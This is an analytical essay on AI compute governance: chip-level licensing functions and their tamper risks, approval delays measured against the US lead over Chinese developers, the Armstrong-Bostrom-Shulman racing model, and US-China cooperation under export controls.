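How secure these functions need to be depends on who is attacking them. An American company that wants to avoid a rule would probably look for a flaw in the licensing software or try to alter the chip's firmware. Signed firmware and similar protections can largely prevent this, and high-end chips already have them in some form. A well-equipped criminal group might work out a secret key by measuring the chip's power use, or disturb the voltage while the chip checks its license. A state laboratory could rewire individual chips, but probably not thousands of them. Ansari therefore thinks a state is more dangerous if it can plant a weakness at the factory.

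*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on flexHEGs, points out that an attacker would need to compromise a large number of devices to train a forbidden model, but might need only one to steal a finished model from the protected system. Chip functions are therefore better suited to preventing unapproved training than to preventing theft.

Factory inspections could catch large batches of altered devices. If inspectors test a random share *p* of all devices and *n* of them are compromised, then:

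chance of testing at least one compromised device = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of checking at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, and a 99% chance for a batch of 5,000. The test still has to detect the flaw, and it cannot catch tampering after delivery.

Time is a bigger obstacle for domestic rules than tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop these functions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. A legislature could require approval for large clusters much sooner, and chip functions would at best help to enforce the requirement later. Ansari advises governments to pay for the research and not to pass laws that assume the technology already exists.

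Older chips would also remain in use. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the changeover will make up only about 3% of the total four years later. That is too little for a rival to stay at the frontier, but the largest sites could still use their old chips for training runs ten times the size of California's threshold, as they can today. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of large stocks of older AI chips as well as new ones.

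### Who controls the chips

The most serious objection to these tools is that they give a few people great power. When the Commerce Department objected to Fable 5 in June, it had to send Anthropic a letter, and Anthropic itself switched off the model. If Anthropic's chips had needed a new license every month, the department could also have stopped the company's training just by not renewing the license. Sastry and colleagues, who generally favor compute governance, warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse tools such as chip registries, and that monitoring could leak personal and commercial secrets.

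Licensing could also benefit large companies. Developers that already have approval would have good reason to lobby for a slow and expensive process that keeps newcomers out, so their support for domestic licensing is weak evidence that it would be good for the public. A high compute threshold would limit the damage by exempting universities and small companies, but it would do little for a start-up trying to compete at the frontier.

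The usual remedy is to divide the power among governments. Petrie and others have proposed that certain licenses require approval from all or most of a group of governments, so that no single one could shut a developer down. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using two guarantee processors from rival groups of countries and locking the device if their outputs differ. They think the extra cost could be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing control of an off-switch.

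Dividing control also slows licensing. If each of five governments can refuse a license, a government that wants to abuse the system can't order a shutdown alone, but it can still block a run. If only three of the five have to agree, no single government can block a run, and developers don't have to wait for the two slowest.

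## How much approval delay a lead can absorb

With a seven-month lead over the nearest unconstrained competitor, a developer that needs approval to release can spend three months on reviews and still release first. Chip controls add months to that lead, and a general version of the lag formula above gives a rough estimate of how many.

### From a chip shortage to a lag in months

The formula uses *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by software efficiency (the gains from better algorithms and data).

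Suppose developer A has effective compute E, its rival B has E ÷ r, and both multiply theirs by g each year. After t years, B has (E ÷ r) × g^t. B reaches A's present level when this equals E, which happens when g^t = r. Therefore:

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln g

With r = 14 and g = 12, the lag is ln 14 ÷ ln 12, or just over a year. A keeps improving during that year, so B stays about a year behind for as long as r and g don't change. The lag grows only with the logarithm of r, so even a huge chip disadvantage produces a fairly modest lag. If r rose from 14 to 196, the lag would only double.

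Those values of r and g are only illustrative. For g, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The rate of software progress is much less certain. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is about threefold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, threefold software progress gives a g of 15, and tenfold gives 50.

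There are at least three ways to estimate r. The United States has about 7.2 times as much of the world's recently added computing power as China. The largest American site, Colossus 2, had reached 1.5 million H100e by November, 11.5 times as much as Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. And Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 4.2 × 10^24, a ratio of 15.7. (It labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative".)

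| Basis for r | r | Lag if software improves 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National computing power | 7.2 | 10 months | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Largest sites | 11.5 | 13 months | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Training runs in 2025 | 15.7 | 14 months | 12 | 8 | 6 |

### Why the measured lag is shorter

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. In a typical case, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, nearly seven months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 on its release in April. The formula predicts a lag of nine to 12 months if software improves threefold a year, and six to eight if it improves tenfold.

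One explanation is that software progress really is about tenfold a year. Another is that followers improve faster than leaders, because they can copy published methods and learn from stronger models' answers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research organization MIRI, examined the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. It found that the compute needed to match an existing level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. If B's training compute also grew fivefold a year, B could make up a 15.7-fold disadvantage in about six to eight months.

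This explanation is partly circular. Researchers infer fast software progress largely from cases where a newer model matches an older one with much less compute, and some of those newer models are the Chinese models whose short lag the fast progress is supposed to explain.

Training compute is also a poor predictor of capability for individual models. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. With threefold software progress, the formula puts Kimi 21 months behind. But Grok 4 scored only 147.4, about two months ahead of Kimi at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year. It also scored below GPT-5, which used less than a seventh as much compute. Some developers evidently get much less capability from their chips than others do.

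The measured lag is also backward-looking, and B may need longer than that to reach A's present level if its compute grows more slowly than A's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Suppose r is 15.7, software improves tenfold a year, and B's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of quarterly AI chip sales worldwide. B then needs about ten months to reach A's present level, although its measured lag is eight months.

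### What the controls add, and what reviews use up

Halving B's compute adds ln 2 ÷ ln g years to its lag. That is about three months if software improves threefold a year and two if it improves tenfold. Both are less than the four or five months estimated above, which assumed slower growth. If the controls cut B's compute by only a fifth, they add a month at most. So strict controls might roughly offset the delay from a 90-day approval process, and weak ones the delay from a single 30-day review.

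The lead A needs grows exponentially with the length of the approval delay. To absorb a delay of d years, A needs g^d times as much effective compute as B. With tenfold software progress, this is 2.7 times as much for a three-month delay, 7.1 times for six months and 50 times for a year.

A 30-day review is shorter than every measured lag above, though only slightly shorter than the 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3 on one index. Three such reviews in a row would take three months, leaving four months of the average seven-month lead but only one month when the gap is at its four-month minimum. If one party then asked for a change and all three had to start again, the reviews would take six months and B could release first. A legislature should probably plan around the minimum gap, since a single unusually good Chinese model can eliminate A's lead.

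The lead is also changing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. But the trend may be reversing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and American developers' defenses against copying. If the average lead rose from seven months to nine, A's lead could absorb two more 30-day reviews.

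All of this assumes that A is the leader. Between November 18 and December 11, 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 154.0, 149.9 and 152.0 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out during the same weeks, scored 144.6. At 14 points of progress a year, it was about eight months behind Google's model but less than five behind Anthropic's. A rule that delayed only Anthropic by three months would have used up most of its lead over DeepSeek and left it further behind Google, which chip export controls don't slow.

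### Delay before release and delay before training

Suppose A finishes a model every six months and starts training the next one immediately. B follows the same schedule five months behind. If A must pass a 90-day review before each release, it still finishes its models in months 6, 12, 18 and 24 but releases them in months 9, 15, 21 and 27. Each release is three months late, but the delay doesn't grow, because A keeps using its models in-house and training new ones during the reviews.

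Now suppose the review comes before training, and A can't apply until it finishes its previous model because it needs that model to help design the next one. Each generation then takes nine months instead of six.

| Generation | B releases | A releases, with review before release | A releases, with review before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 11 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| 2 | Month 17 | Month 15 | Month 18 |
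| 3 | Month 23 | Month 21 | Month 27 |
| 4 | Month 29 | Month 27 | Month 36 |

A stays two months ahead if the review comes before release. If the review comes before training, the delay grows with every generation, so no fixed lead can absorb it. A falls behind in the second generation and is seven months behind by the fourth.

A can avoid most of this loss if the regulator lets it apply early. Belfield notes that companies already plan and check a frontier run at length before starting it, and that few companies do more than one or two such runs a year. If A can submit its plan three months before the previous model is ready, the review adds no delay. Applying early doesn't help with a review before *internal use*, because the reviewers need the finished model to test.

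An approval delay sets A back further if models speed up the work on their successors. A three-month wait makes a six-month cycle 50% longer, but a two-month cycle two and a half times as long. A rival that also has a two-month cycle but doesn't wait can complete two generations before A completes one.

How far this speed-up could go depends on the returns to software research. If doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles software efficiency, AI systems that do the research could keep accelerating progress without any more chips. Epoch AI's article finds that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. It leans against runaway acceleration because many of the biggest efficiency gains seem to appear only when developers also use more training compute. If that's right, a rival short of chips can't get far ahead during A's review, so chip controls make it safer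 for A to wait for approval. If software can improve quickly without more chips, the controls give less protection just when a delay would do the most damage to A's lead.

A rule that covers only releases therefore delays A much less, but it lets A use an unreviewed model to build the next one. A regulator worried about internal use could allow some of it under supervision during the tests.

The size of the lead matters little when the approval is for a *correction*. If A finds a dangerous flaw in a model that people are already using, the flaw remains for as long as the review takes, however far behind B is. It makes more sense to let A fix the flaw immediately and have the fix reviewed afterward.

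### The racing model

A can use the time its lead provides to take precautions, but it might prefer to get further ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this choice with a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

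A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can win just by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

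s = μ ÷ (e × n)

(If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.) More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. The table shows the risk of disaster for μ = 2, using this formula and the paper's formulas for two other cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
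| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern supports reducing the number of competing teams, though these percentages aren't forecasts. With full information and an enmity of 1, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. Keeping five teams but halving their enmity lowers it to 45%. So if chip controls removed three of five teams but doubled the enmity between the remaining two from 0.5 to 1, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%.

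More teams can sometimes lower the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

Information usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no larger than s × (1 − e), so the leader can safely choose:

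s = Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40%, which is the buying-time argument in mathematical form. But the lead is measured only against the second team, so if the top two developers are both American, slowing a Chinese developer in fourth place doesn't make the leader any safer.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and several of them share the market. Its teams can't improve their capabilities, make binding agreements or learn about safety during the race. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the harm a trailing developer could do with a system that is dangerous but not the best.

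The model also lets each team choose its own safety level, which an approval rule is meant to prevent. If the law required complete safety from A but not from B, A's score would be c − 1, and B could drop all precautions to compete. A would be certain to win only if its capability exceeded B's by more than 1. If the regulated team's lead is too small, an approval rule could therefore let the less careful team win.

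### Do developers spend the lead on caution?

Amodei has argued that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully while still staying ahead. He would use common laws and standards to handle the race between companies within democracies. According to Brookings, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that if superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) is within reach, the United States should restrict every layer of the chip supply chain as strictly as it can enforce.

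Critics reply that American companies will use the buffer to race each other. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. Chinese models were then about seven months behind on average, enough for a pause of several months. The leading American developers were much closer to one another, so competition at home is the more plausible reason for dropping the commitment. But an open-ended pause could outlast any lead, so dropping that commitment doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse a three-month pause.

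The government hasn't used the lead for much caution either. When Trump and Xi agreed on a system of AI alerts in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His executive order in June had called for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, a small part of a seven-month lead.

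There are some signs of caution. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview in-house for six weeks, and an 18-day shutdown followed the Commerce Department's letter in June. But nobody has shown that developers or officials would have acted faster if China had been closer behind.

Events so far therefore support the critics on voluntary restraint. They don't refute Amodei's full argument, since he wants laws to restrain the companies at home and Congress hasn't passed any. Chip controls can give a legislature room to impose a delay, but they give a company with strong domestic rivals little reason to choose one.

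### If superintelligence isn't near

Critics also say that the controls matter less if AI will improve gradually for a long time. Brookings argued in February that strict controls might be justified if getting superintelligence a few years early would give a country a permanent advantage, but that otherwise they mostly cut American companies out of the world's largest chip market.

AI progress didn't plateau as Brookings assumed, but that doesn't prove superintelligence is near or that the first country to build it would stay ahead for good.

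If superintelligence is far off, the controls would be less valuable, and an approval-bound developer would also lose less by waiting. If A falls three months behind in an ordinary market, it loses customers and can win some of them back with its next model. Three months would be decisive only in something like the winner-takes-all race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off therefore has less reason to restrict chips, but also less reason to exempt its companies from approval because of foreign competition.

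Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discounts chips for a different reason. It says the race is increasingly about who gets AI into wide use first and benefits most from it, which doesn't always take the largest model. On this view, a long wait before release can set A back even if its model is still the best when it comes out, because businesses may have built their products around B's in the meantime. Chatham House wants to combine chip controls with training thresholds and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, so that a rival has to get around several barriers at once.

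### Do the controls prevent agreement with China?

In the racing model, hostility matters about as much as the number of racers, so chip controls could do harm if they turned Beijing against cooperation on safety. An agreement with Beijing could also reduce the lead A needs, if China delayed its own developers' releases for similar reviews.

The US and Chinese governments made some progress in 2026 while the controls were in force. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

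Six days later, BIS issued its rule on renting chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said the rule went against the two sides' common understandings. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm, hour-long meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

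New controls are therefore compatible with modest cooperation, at least for a few days after their announcement, but they may still rule out anything more ambitious. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Even the incident channel was vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. We can't tell whether the two governments would have agreed on more without the chip dispute, because Trump's reluctance to add guardrails would still have been an obstacle.

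Talks could also lead teams to take more risks, which the racing model predicts when a team learns that a rival is close. Former US officials told Chow that talking to Beijing would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Exchanging methods for testing models, as Bessent proposed, may be a good compromise because it can make both sides' models safer without revealing exactly how capable they are.

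Controls might even help bring about an agreement. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. China would then have a reason to adopt approval requirements like A's, at least while its own chips remain scarce and slower. The United States would have to be willing to sell chips in return for such rules. So far it has used chip access mainly in trade bargaining, and its conditions for selling the H200 to China don't require Beijing to review Chinese developers' models.
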